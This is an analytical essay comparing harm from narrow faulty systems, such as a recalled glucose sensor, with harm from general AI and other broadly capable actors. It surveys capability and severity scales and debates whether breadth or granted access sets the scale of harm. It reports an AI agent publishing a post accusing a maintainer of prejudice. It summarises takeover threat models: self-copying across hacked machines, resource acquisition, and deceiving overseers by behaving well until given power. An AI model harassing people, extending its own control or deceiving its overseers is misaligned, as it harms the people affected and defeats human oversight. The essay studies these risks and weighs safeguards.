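# Harm from narrow faulty systems compared with harm from broadly capable actors

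## What is being compared, and how harm is measured

Many machines and programs do a single job, as a pacemaker or a payroll program does, and a fault in one can seriously harm the people who depend on it. Humans can also kill or ruin people, by accident or on purpose, and they have many more ways to do it, because one person can drive a truck, forge a signature and talk a crowd into a riot. AI systems that handle many kinds of task now belong in the comparison too. Safety engineers, regulators and AI researchers have reason to ask how the harm from these sources compares in scale, and whether actors with broader abilities have broader effects on the world.

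In November 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors gave readings below the wearer's true blood sugar. A falsely low reading may lead someone with diabetes to eat too much carbohydrate, or to skip or delay insulin. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* puts the number of affected sensors at about 3 million.

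Three months later an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, turned it down. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. In a blog entry titled *12th February 2026*, the programmer Willison (2026) took the account to be an AI agent running on software called OpenClaw, and thought the agent had written the post itself.

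Measured by deaths, the sensor did far more harm than the blog post, which killed nobody. But the sensor could fail only by giving a wrong reading. The agent went from editing chart code to publicly attacking a person, and it is hard to list in advance what else it could have done.

### Narrow, general and broadly capable

A narrow system is built to do one task or a few closely related tasks, whether or not it uses AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI in nearly the same words and gives chess programs and web search ranking as examples. The wider term "narrow system" also covers the glucose sensor and the many dangerous single-purpose machines that contain no AI.

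A general AI system can do many different kinds of task, including some that nobody specifically built it for. Bengio and colleagues call this general-purpose AI. They distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would equal or surpass humans at all or almost all cognitive tasks. A broadly capable actor is any human, organised group of humans or general AI system that can act competently in many domains. People stay broadly capable while they do narrow jobs. A train driver, for example, could leave the cab, phone a newspaper or derail the train on purpose.

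Narrow and general are ends of a scale, and a system's place on it depends partly on how finely one divides tasks. The model AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, which most people would call one task. Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this kind to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design certain peptides, which a biologist would call different tasks.

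Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turn the scale into grades. G.1 is a system with one speciality that it cannot carry over even to closely related tasks. G.2 covers a family of related tasks, G.3 several different domains, G.4 most human cognitive domains and G.5 all of them. (There is also a mathematical ideal of generality, performance across every computable problem, though no computer can calculate it.)

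The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) counts a model as general-purpose if it can perform, or people can adapt it to perform, a wide variety of tasks, and still counts it as general-purpose after someone has adapted it to a narrower set. This rule matters a good deal for classifying accidents. A shop's refund chatbot built on a large language model is a general AI system in a narrow job, so if it starts giving customers medical advice, that counts as a general system's failure. The same edition leaves the risks of narrow AI outside its scope, though it acknowledges that they can be significant and mentions biased hiring, car crashes and harmful treatment recommendations. The safety reports therefore don't compare the two kinds of harm, though they supply definitions for doing so.

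### Skill, breadth, autonomy and authority

Calling one system "more capable" or "more powerful" than another can mean at least four things. Even the careful definition of capabilities in Bengio and colleagues combines two of them, the tasks that a human or an AI system can perform "and how competently it can perform them".

Skill is how well an actor does a given task, and breadth of capability is how many different kinds of task it can do well. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was extremely skilled at Go but could do nothing else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade its breadth G.1. They give G.3 to ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, which did many kinds of task, a lot of them poorly.

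Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their autonomy grades from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.1, a system automates a single task and a person directly oversees the rest. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at A.5 it works with no oversight. A narrower system can be more autonomous than a broader one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo self-driving car A.4 for autonomy but only G.2 for generality, because all it does is drive. They give ChatGPT-3.5, the broader system, A.2 for autonomy.

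Granted authority is the set of decisions, machines, money or data that people have put under a system's control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate scale for it, but they give the example of an AI financial adviser, which may only recommend trades or may execute trades worth millions of dollars by itself. The software could be identical in both cases, with the same skill and breadth. Similarly, a night watchman and a head of state are both broadly capable, but the head of state can do more damage, mostly because other people have put more under that person's control.

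This matters because the four tend to rise together. Somebody who buys a system that can do many tasks will probably connect it to more tools and check its work less often. If the system then causes a large accident, people may blame its breadth for damage that resulted from its access. Isolating the effect of breadth requires comparing cases that differ in breadth but have roughly the same autonomy and authority, and such cases are scarce.

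### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the closest thing to a common scale for comparing a small machine that moves objects with a capable program that only produces language. Their measure, efficacy, is an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal effect on it, and it has two components.

One part is how much control the agent has over its environment. An observer has none, a constrained agent has few actions or actions with little effect, an intermediate agent can make substantial and lasting changes, and a comprehensive agent has nearly full control. The other part is the kind of environment. In a simulated environment, such as a board game, people can often reset everything. In a mediated one, the agent affects the outside world only through people, who have to interpret its output and act on it. In a physical one, the agent moves or changes material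 things directly.

| Kind of environment | Observer | Constrained agent | Intermediate agent | Comprehensive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated by people | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Outside the observer's column, each step down or to the right adds one to the rating. A constrained agent in the physical world and an intermediate agent in a mediated world are therefore both rated E.3.

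A chatbot that advises thousands of people about their medicines can change far more than a factory arm that can only swing through one arc. But the chatbot's advice can't physically affect anyone until a person reads it, believes it and swallows something, and the person can stop at any of those points. The arm can hit a worker in its path without anyone else acting first, and the injury can't be undone. In the matrix, the absence of a human in between counts as much as one full step of extra power.

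That is a reasonable rule of thumb, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer it only as a heuristic for judging agents in advance. It has some odd results. Complete control of a simulation also gets E.3, although it is hard to see how that could hurt anyone outside the simulation. The glucose sensor associated with seven deaths is not an AI agent, but on this grid it would most naturally count as constrained and mediated, because it shows a number and the patient decides what to do. That would give it E.2, the same rating that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give to ChatGPT-3.5.

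The matrix misses two things in this case. First, it counts the human in the middle as a safeguard, but a patient has little reason to doubt a sensor that the FDA describes as intended to replace blood glucose testing for treatment decisions. The patients mostly passed the error along. Second, the matrix rates one agent at a time, so a fault in 3 million copies scores the same as a fault in one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves suggest adding scale, speed and reversibility as dimensions.

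### Counting harm

Deaths are the easiest harm to compare across very different causes, followed by money, but both measures leave a lot out. A leak of medical records may kill nobody and cost little, yet affect a million people who can never make the information private again. So it also helps to ask how many people an event reached and whether anyone can undo the harm, as a bank can by refunding a wrong charge. Another measure is breadth of effect, which is how many people, places and areas of life an actor's actions change. The faulty sensors reached a great many people, but in only one area of life, their diabetes.

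The most usable severity scale comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The 272 participants judged AI risks on five levels of severity across ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, environmental damage, civil rights and privacy. Three of these areas are enough to show how the levels work.

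| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
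| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion and above | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Catastrophic harm starts at more than 1 million deaths or about $100 billion in losses. This threshold is fairly low: Saeri and colleagues point out that one forecasting tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths. It is still far above the harm from the glucose sensors, whose seven deaths put them at level 3. If "casualties" includes the 860 people seriously injured, the sensors move up to level 4, which suggests how rough the levels are. The blog post about Shambaugh would be at level 1, though none of the ten areas really covers one person's reputation.

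A loss of $50 billion fits no level in the money column, because Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test but left level 4 unchanged. They had found that some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They also warn that equal levels in different columns may not be equally bad, and the thresholds support this. Level 3 begins at one casualty or $1 million. Level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death, a tenth of the level 3 figure. If a death is worth the same at every level, a financial disaster therefore reaches the top of the scale more easily than a lethal one.

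### Total harm and worst-case harm

Suppose a company has 100,000 infusion pumps in use, each attached to one patient. A software fault occasionally makes a pump deliver an overdose, and over ten years it kills 500 people, one at a time. Suppose also that a single general AI system has access to many kinds of equipment. Over the same ten years, it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 20,000 people and a 99% chance of killing nobody.

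The AI system's expected toll is 1% of 20,000, or 200 deaths, compared with 500 for the pumps, so the pumps are worse on total harm. The AI system is worse on worst-case harm, the damage from the most severe plausible event, with 20,000 deaths compared with one for the pumps. Both comparisons are correct, but an insurer setting premiums would look mainly at total harm, while a government preparing for emergencies would have to plan for the worst case.

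Ten years of death records would be weak evidence of which system is more dangerous. In 99 cases out of 100, they would show 500 deaths from the pumps and none from the AI system, which would look perfectly safe. If the true chance of disaster were 2.5% rather than 1%, the expected totals would be equal, but nobody could tell those two probabilities apart by watching one system for a decade. Arguments about rare disasters therefore have to rely on evidence other than the count of past deaths, such as what the system can reach and how it behaves in tests.

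The pump figures are for all 100,000 copies, counted as one system because they share one fault. Counted separately, each pump kills an average of 0.005 people in ten years, which sounds almost harmless. A general AI model can also run in thousands of copies, so a fair comparison has to count copies the same way for both.

A more awkward assumption in the example is that the pumps fail independently. If the company can send new software to every pump overnight, one bad update could overdose 100,000 patients before morning. That is the pumps' ceiling on harm, the most damage they could do through what they control, and it is five times the size of the AI system's disaster. How close the pumps come to that ceiling depends on coupling, which is how directly and quickly a failure in one part of a larger system spreads to other parts. With a shared update channel and no staged rollout, the narrow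 system could be worse on both counts.

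## The view that breadth of capability decides the scale of harm

Many researchers who worry about general AI think it is dangerous because of its breadth. A faulty glucose sensor can only misread glucose, but a system capable of nearly any task could presumably fail at any of them. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) states this view concisely.

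One paper gives a timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016. It includes a 1982 program that learned to cheat instead of making discoveries, a factory robot that grabbed and killed a man in 2015, and a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter. The paper excludes failures that anyone caused on purpose and lists only the first failure of each kind. It generalizes from the list: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." For example, software that writes jokes will sometimes be unfunny, and an AI doctor will misdiagnose some patients in ways that a human doctor would not.

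Yampolskiy and Spellchecker treat an artificial general intelligence as a superset of all narrow AIs. They expect it to have every narrow system's failures, combinations of those failures, and new "superfailures" that might threaten humanity's existence. They consider the failures of narrow AI moderate, about as serious as cybersecurity failures, but think a single failure of a superintelligent system, whose abilities far exceed those of humans, could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. Yampolskiy repeats that contrast in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018).

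### From more failures to worse failures

Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Any AI system built to do X will eventually fail to do X.
2. A narrow system has only one X, so its failures stay within X.
3. A general system can do what all the narrow systems do, so it can fail in all the ways that they can.
4. It can also fail in ways that combine several of those failures, and in ways open to no narrow system.
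5. Its failures will therefore be more severe.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, partly because no track record could refute it. A system that has never failed might still fail later, as Yampolskiy and Spellchecker remark about security systems. The premise also doesn't specify a failure rate, so it covers both a pump that fails every hour and one that fails once a century.

Premise 2 is true of a narrow system's mistake but not of the damage that mistake can cause. The timeline includes the early-warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983. The system failed only at its single task, yet a government that believed the report might have started a nuclear war. The timeline also includes the stock-trading software that Yampolskiy and Spellchecker blame for the "trillion dollar flash crash" of 2010. Neither example fits well with the description of narrow failures as moderate.

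Premise 3 conflates what a system can attempt with what it is in a position to damage. A general AI system may be able to calculate insulin doses, but it can't cause an overdose until someone connects it to a pump or follows its advice. It might also calculate doses better than the narrow program it replaces, which would make overdoses rarer.

Even if premise 3 holds, and a general system can fail in every way that a collection of narrow systems can, it follows only that the general system's worst failure is at least as bad as the worst of theirs. For example, if 100 different machines can each kill at most three people when they fail, a general system that takes over all 100 jobs has 100 times as many kinds of failure, but the worst of them still kills three people.

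A larger disaster requires the failures to happen together. One flaw in the general system could cause them all at once, killing 300 people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses how a weakness in one model may affect all the applications that rely on it. Breadth can increase harm this way, because only a general model could do 100 different jobs. Still, the separate machines could have caused as many deaths between them, and one fault spread just as widely across 3 million glucose sensors, which have no breadth of capability.

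So the conclusion doesn't follow from the argument as it stands. The superset argument is stronger as an argument about prediction, a form that predates the 2016 paper. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the engineers of a nuclear reactor imagine specific events, such as a failed valve or an overheating core, and design the reactor so that none of them becomes a catastrophe. A toaster's designer plans only for bread, so cloth put in the toaster may catch fire.

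An AI system that works across thousands of contexts will keep meeting situations its designers did not foresee. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that the designers can't specify safety as a list of permitted behaviors and would have to specify it by consequences, such as "do whatever does not result in harm to humans". That only works if the system itself can foresee the consequences of what it does. They compare the designer to an engineer who has no idea how an airplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but promises that it is very safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued similarly in a 2014 post on safety engineering that AI that acts autonomously in arbitrary domains looks particularly hard to verify, and that making it safe is more than an extension of making narrow AI safe.

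If that is right, engineers cannot calculate in advance a limit on the harm a broadly capable system could do. That is a good reason for caution, but the worst case may still turn out to be small.

### Abilities that combine

The claim that breadth makes failures worse, and not just more numerous, depends on two further premises. The first is that a broad system can combine its abilities to do things that no set of separate narrow systems could do. The second is that it can extend its control beyond what people gave it.

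Bostrom and Yudkowsky support the first point by comparing humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a bee can't build a dam. A human can learn to do both by watching. Humans have also walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors had to deal with anything like a vacuum. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the important ability is to foresee the results of millions of different actions across many domains and choose among those actions.

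The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of abilities. Ten abilities give 45 pairs, while 20 give 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. Most of these combinations are useless, such as chess with recipe translation, and a plan that relies on many abilities can fail at any of them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre notes that in a task with 20 steps, each step must be about 97% reliable for the whole to succeed half the time. At 90% per step, the chance of success falls to about 12%. A system with broad but unreliable abilities will therefore fail partway through many of its plans, including harmful ones.

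A random malfunction is also unlikely to hit on one of the rare combinations that would do enormous damage, so something has to search for one. Goal-oriented behavior, as described in *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to AI as an extinction threat, would supply that search. MIRI uses the term to mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome. The system doesn't need human-like desires or emotions.

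MIRI uses the example of Stockfish, the strongest chess program. Nothing an opponent does will make Stockfish stop playing to win, but it changes its plan at once when the opponent blocks it. It takes pieces and limits the opponent's options without hatred, because doing so helps it win. Stockfish is harmless because it can only make chess moves. MIRI argues that a system able to carry out long, complicated projects in the world would need the same persistence and far broader skills, since any long plan will keep meeting obstacles.

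This changes the argument more than its proponents tend to acknowledge. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mostly counted malfunctions, cases in which a system was bad at its job. MIRI worries about harm from a system that is extremely good at reaching a goal its developers never intended. The 2016 paper's claim that severity is "proportionate to AIs' capability" makes little sense for malfunctions, because a more capable system should often malfunction less, but it makes much more sense for skilled pursuit of the wrong goal.

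### Systems that extend their own control

The second premise would remove the ceiling on harm, because a system that starts with one pump could get control of other things.

Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, gave an early argument that general AI would threaten humanity's existence even if an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI designs ever better AI, were impossible. Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, thought such an explosion fairly likely, but skeptics at the time often dismissed the whole subject because the idea sounded like science fiction. Sufficiently advanced systems would tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals were, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers. A general system with internet access could also break into thousands of machines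 and copy itself onto them, which would make it hard to shut down, a problem Krakovna notes ordinary computer viruses already cause.

The essay also claims that the unintended consequences of general AI would probably be far worse than those of narrow AI. Its narrow example is an evolutionary search program that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but instead built a makeshift radio that picked up the signal from neighboring computers. This is an awkward case for the idea that narrow systems stay within their assigned task, since the solution used equipment the experimenters had not considered part of it. But the program could only rearrange a circuit board, so the surprise hurt nobody. Krakovna expects worse from general AI because it would be "more opaque and more powerful", and the added power matters at least as much as the breadth.

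Krakovna borrows another step in the argument from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. If designers leave something important out of a system's goal, the system is likely to push that thing to an extreme. If a self-driving car's only goal is to reach the airport quickly, nothing in that goal leads it to obey speed limits or avoid pedestrians. The car is narrow, so the mechanism doesn't depend on breadth, but breadth changes how many omitted things a system can affect. A car can sacrifice the safety of people near the road, while a system that also runs companies and designs chemicals could sacrifice much more.

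MIRI quotes Russell's comparison of the world to "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people do. It argues that technology would turn those better moves into physical control. It asks readers to imagine, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, which would give them about 200 years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time, but it still expects such a system to win a conflict for the same reason that a modern army would defeat a medieval one. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene.

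That figure depends on much more than breadth. It assumes that systems far exceed human skill in almost everything and that their developers failed to set their goals correctly. It also relies on the exaggerated claim that AI vastly exceeds human ability at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. Chess programs took about four decades to go from playing complete games to beating the world champion. If general systems spend several years near human level, people will have time to study them and perhaps use them for safety research.

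MIRI doubts that such study would settle much, because a system's good behavior when it has no real chance of taking over may reveal little about how it would behave if it had one. MIRI compares this to watching somebody play a board game when they know they have an audience, and judging from that whether they would abuse power. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a figure above 90%. For that, tests on weaker systems would have to fail to carry over in nearly every respect that matters, and MIRI gives reasons why they might fail rather than evidence that they usually would.

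Years earlier, Yudkowsky, who worked at MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, had more modestly warned against assuming too soon that anyone understands AI (*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, 2008). That warning applies to confident predictions of disaster as well as confident reassurance.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Few people who hold this view now base it on breadth alone. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Generality here is close to breadth of capability, and intelligence is close to skill. Aguirre takes AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence", and wrote in March 2025 that only humans then had high levels of all three properties.

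Generality makes a system less predictable. Aguirre distinguishes a system's scope (the domains in which it works), its behavior (the kinds of things it does) and its results (its actual outputs). A chess program's results can surprise everyone, since a person who could predict its moves could beat it, but its scope and behavior are predictable because it only plays chess. With general AI, all three can be unpredictable. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and the model developed many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

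The three properties make each other worse. When an unpredictable system only gives advice, a person decides whether to follow it, but an autonomous system acts without that check. High intelligence makes a long plan more likely to succeed, but also makes its flaws harder for a supervisor to see. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than the chief executive does. The company may still follow orders, but the chief executive can no longer keep track of what it is doing.

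For systems far above human level, Aguirre appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory. It holds that a controller needs roughly as many independent controls as the controlled system has independent ways to vary. A broad system can vary in more ways than a narrow one, so on this argument breadth directly makes control harder. But the law doesn't settle the question, because people often need to prevent only certain outcomes, and one barrier can block many actions at once. A locked pharmacy stops every plan that needs its drugs, including plans the pharmacist hasn't thought of. The barrier fails against a system that can pick the lock or persuade somebody to open it, so the argument again depends on whether the system can extend its own control.

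A system with only one or two of the properties is less dangerous on this account. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, gives an example of each single property:

| High in | Example | Aguirre's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | A bot that bids in auctions | Among the least problematic |
| Generality only | A small language model | Among the least problematic |
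| Intelligence only | AlphaGo | Among the least problematic |
| Any two | A skilled, general system that only answers questions | More useful and riskier, with major efforts needed to manage it |
| All three | Full AGI | Nobody should build it for now |

Aguirre calls systems outside the triple intersection "Tool AI", provided that people keep them under control. Aguirre describes these systems as not inherently unsafe, which is a weaker claim than calling them safe. The chapter illustrates the difference with a chainsaw, which can cut off a leg but, unlike a pet tiger, doesn't act on its own. For any autonomy that people allow, Aguirre wants the kind of guarantees that engineers give for other dangerous equipment, with an estimated probability of failure and a justification for the estimate.

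The "least problematic" label still seems too generous to narrow autonomous systems. An auction bot is harmless largely because little depends on an auction. Software that automatically opens the gates of a dam is also high in autonomy and low in the other two properties, but a fault in it could flood a town. The three properties describe how hard a system is to predict and restrain. How much harm it does also depends on what people have connected it to.

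### Capability and power

That gap is the basis of the main objection to the view. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that the literature on superintelligence treats capability as if it were power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". In the feared sequence, as they describe it, growing capability first gives AI systems more power, and that power then leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to give up on blocking the first step and instead try to make powerful systems benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they want to prevent that growth from giving AI systems more power.

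Narayanan and Kapoor also think that games give the wrong intuition, which counts against Russell's chess example. Computers easily beat people at chess because speed matters so much there, but it matters far less in most other areas. Where people do need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they build narrow tools for the fast part and keep control of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. That prediction matters because persuasion would be an obvious way for a system without a body to gain power.

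Sienicki and Sienicki, who take extinction scenarios seriously, agree that cognitive ability doesn't automatically bring physical, economic or political power. They add that a new ability can also reduce danger, for instance by helping a system detect errors.

MIRI and Aguirre reply that capability tends to become power. MIRI argues that people build AI to have a large effect on the world, so they give it the access it needs. A company could bury a dangerous system deep underground with no network connection, but the system would then be useless. Aguirre emphasizes competition. If rival firms make faster and better decisions with AI, a chief executive has too little time to check every recommendation, and a military commander facing an AI-assisted enemy has even less. Their role may shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead" on whatever the AI recommends.

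This part of the reply is plausible, but it considerably weakens the view that breadth decides the scale of harm. If the harm depends on the access people give a system, they could give it less, and a narrow system with the same access might do the same damage. Aguirre's present-day evidence is that students, companies and artists feel pressure to use AI, which Aguirre grants does not yet feel like a loss of control.

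The rest of the reply is that a sufficiently capable system could take power that nobody offered it, by breaking into computers as Krakovna described or by deceiving the people in charge. Breadth would then matter in its own right, because a system that can write software, read people's messages and plan ahead at least has the means to try, while a glucose sensor can't expand its role however faulty it is. The AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence on whether such systems do try and how far they get.

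One version of the view does not depend on an AI takeover. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, together with the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. Nielsen considers it a mistake to dismiss the risk because a rogue AI seems implausible, as many people do. A perfectly obedient system could still give one person the skills of a team of weapons scientists.

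## The view that granted authority and deployment decide it

A rival view holds that the harm a system can do depends mainly on the equipment, money and people it is connected to, and much less on how many kinds of task it can do. One attraction of this view is that anyone can check those connections before an accident happens.

In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, the Edinburgh computer scientist Bundy (2017) thought that fear of superintelligent machines distracted people from machines that are "too dumb". The successful AI systems of the time did one thing superbly but were useless for anything else. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, couldn't move the pieces on a physical board. People who watch a machine like that win tend to assume it is clever in other ways too, and then they trust it with work it can't do. For example, a medical program may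 recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range.

Bundy argued that such errors threaten individual humans but not humanity, unless people allow a dumb machine to unleash weapons of mass destruction on its own.

### The missile shield

Bundy thought the United States had come close to creating that exception. In 1983 President Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (Star Wars). Satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch, and x-ray lasers would destroy the missiles from space. The lasers would have had to fire within seconds, leaving no time for a person to check the alarm.

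Many computer scientists, including Bundy, argued that the most likely outcome was a false alarm that started the nuclear war the system was supposed to prevent. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, and only the people between the warning and the response had kept those errors from having serious consequences. Bundy and some Edinburgh colleagues met British defence scientists working on the project, who admitted that they agreed. The program later quietly became more sensible. This is one participant's recollection, and participants can overestimate the influence of their own arguments.

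The lasers were meant to hit missiles, not cities, so firing at a missile that wasn't there would have destroyed very little. The danger was presumably that Soviet commanders, who had nuclear weapons, might mistake the laser fire for the start of an attack. An estimate of the most harm a system could do therefore has to include what other people and machines would do in response.

Bundy also forecast that AI would stay narrow, as "a zoo of highly diverse AI machines". That forecast has failed, since a general AI system in 2026 can write software, discuss a diagnosis and break into a computer network. Bundy's reassurance that machines are too limited to threaten humanity unless people give them weapons depended on the forecast, so it no longer holds.

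The warning about weapons applies equally to general systems, because a machine with launch authority is just as dangerous if it can also do other things. The point about misplaced trust also still holds, and general AI may have made the problem worse. Anyone can see where a chess program's competence ends, but a general system will attempt almost anything in the same confident prose, so its users get little warning when they give it a task it can't do reliably. Bundy wanted designers to build systems that recognize their own limits and warn people, which is presumably much harder when those limits are irregular.

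### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow spent years studying harms that fall between one patient getting the wrong treatment and the end of humanity. He started with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of the reactor core melted. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* attributes the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one failure by itself. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

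Perrow's normal accident theory explains such events using two properties of a system. One is how its parts interact. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle won't combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end, so Perrow calls the line linear. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can turn up where nobody expects it. The other property is coupling, which is tight when there is no slack and no time to stop a failure from spreading.

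| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, post offices | Universities |

Systems in the top right cell will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because the system makes it inevitable, even if it is very rare. He concluded that people should abandon, shrink or thoroughly redesign the systems of this kind that could kill hundreds in one accident, and he listed missile defenses in space among the newer candidates.

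The number of kinds of task a part can do is not a factor in the theory. A part that only opens and closes can start the whole sequence, and the extent of the damage depends on what engineers have attached to it.

Perrow concedes that ordinary component failures are far more common than these system accidents. Perrow attributes even Chernobyl and the gas leak at Bhopal in India to large, avoidable mistakes, so the theory explains fewer of the famous disasters than one might expect. Perrow also stresses how much has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that had the potential to be as bad as Bhopal, but other conditions, such as the right wind or an unwarned crowd nearby, were missing. The chemicals people choose to store limit how bad an accident can be, and the actual toll depends heavily on luck.

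Engineers have objected that the theory is too gloomy. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Perrow considers only one remedy, adding backup devices. Backups do add complexity, and sometimes they cause the accident. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also use a less hazardous material, loosen the coupling or add an interlock that physically prevents a dangerous action. Air traffic controllers, for example, loosen the coupling by keeping aircraft far apart, so there is time to correct a mistake.

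Dulac and colleagues add that people can give a ship lifeboats without predicting every way it could sink. This is a decent answer to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's worry about unforeseen situations, since designers may be able to limit the consequences of a failure without knowing its cause.

Breadth can still matter because it adds complexity. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, warn that giving AI components a broader role makes the whole system harder to understand and so causes more normal accidents. For example, a hospital that uses one general AI system to check prescriptions and order supplies has linked two jobs that used to fail separately.

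### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to general AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity, which transformed the world, but over decades and under human control. Their argument depends mostly on a distinction between capability and power. They point out that people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. If power comes from tools, people can decide how much power an AI system gets.

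Narayanan and Kapoor have evidence that the people who decide whether to deploy AI are at least slow to do so, though whether they will decide sensibly is a separate question. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, whereas AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm.

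Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports their argument less well. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what a doctor had already worked out. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why hospitals are right to be wary of complex models, even though these hospitals were using the tool.

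Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to earn its access in stages. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as fast as possible steals them, its owners will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory. Staged access works well against clumsy systems, but much less well against one that behaves perfectly until it has the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and they expect AI to help people detect it.

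Narayanan and Kapoor take most of their proposed limits from older branches of engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its present task requires, so an assistant that books meetings can't open the payroll. A circuit breaker stops operations automatically when some measure passes a threshold, as regulators required for stock trading after the 2010 flash crash. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical of having a person approve every action, because the person soon approves everything, or else the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

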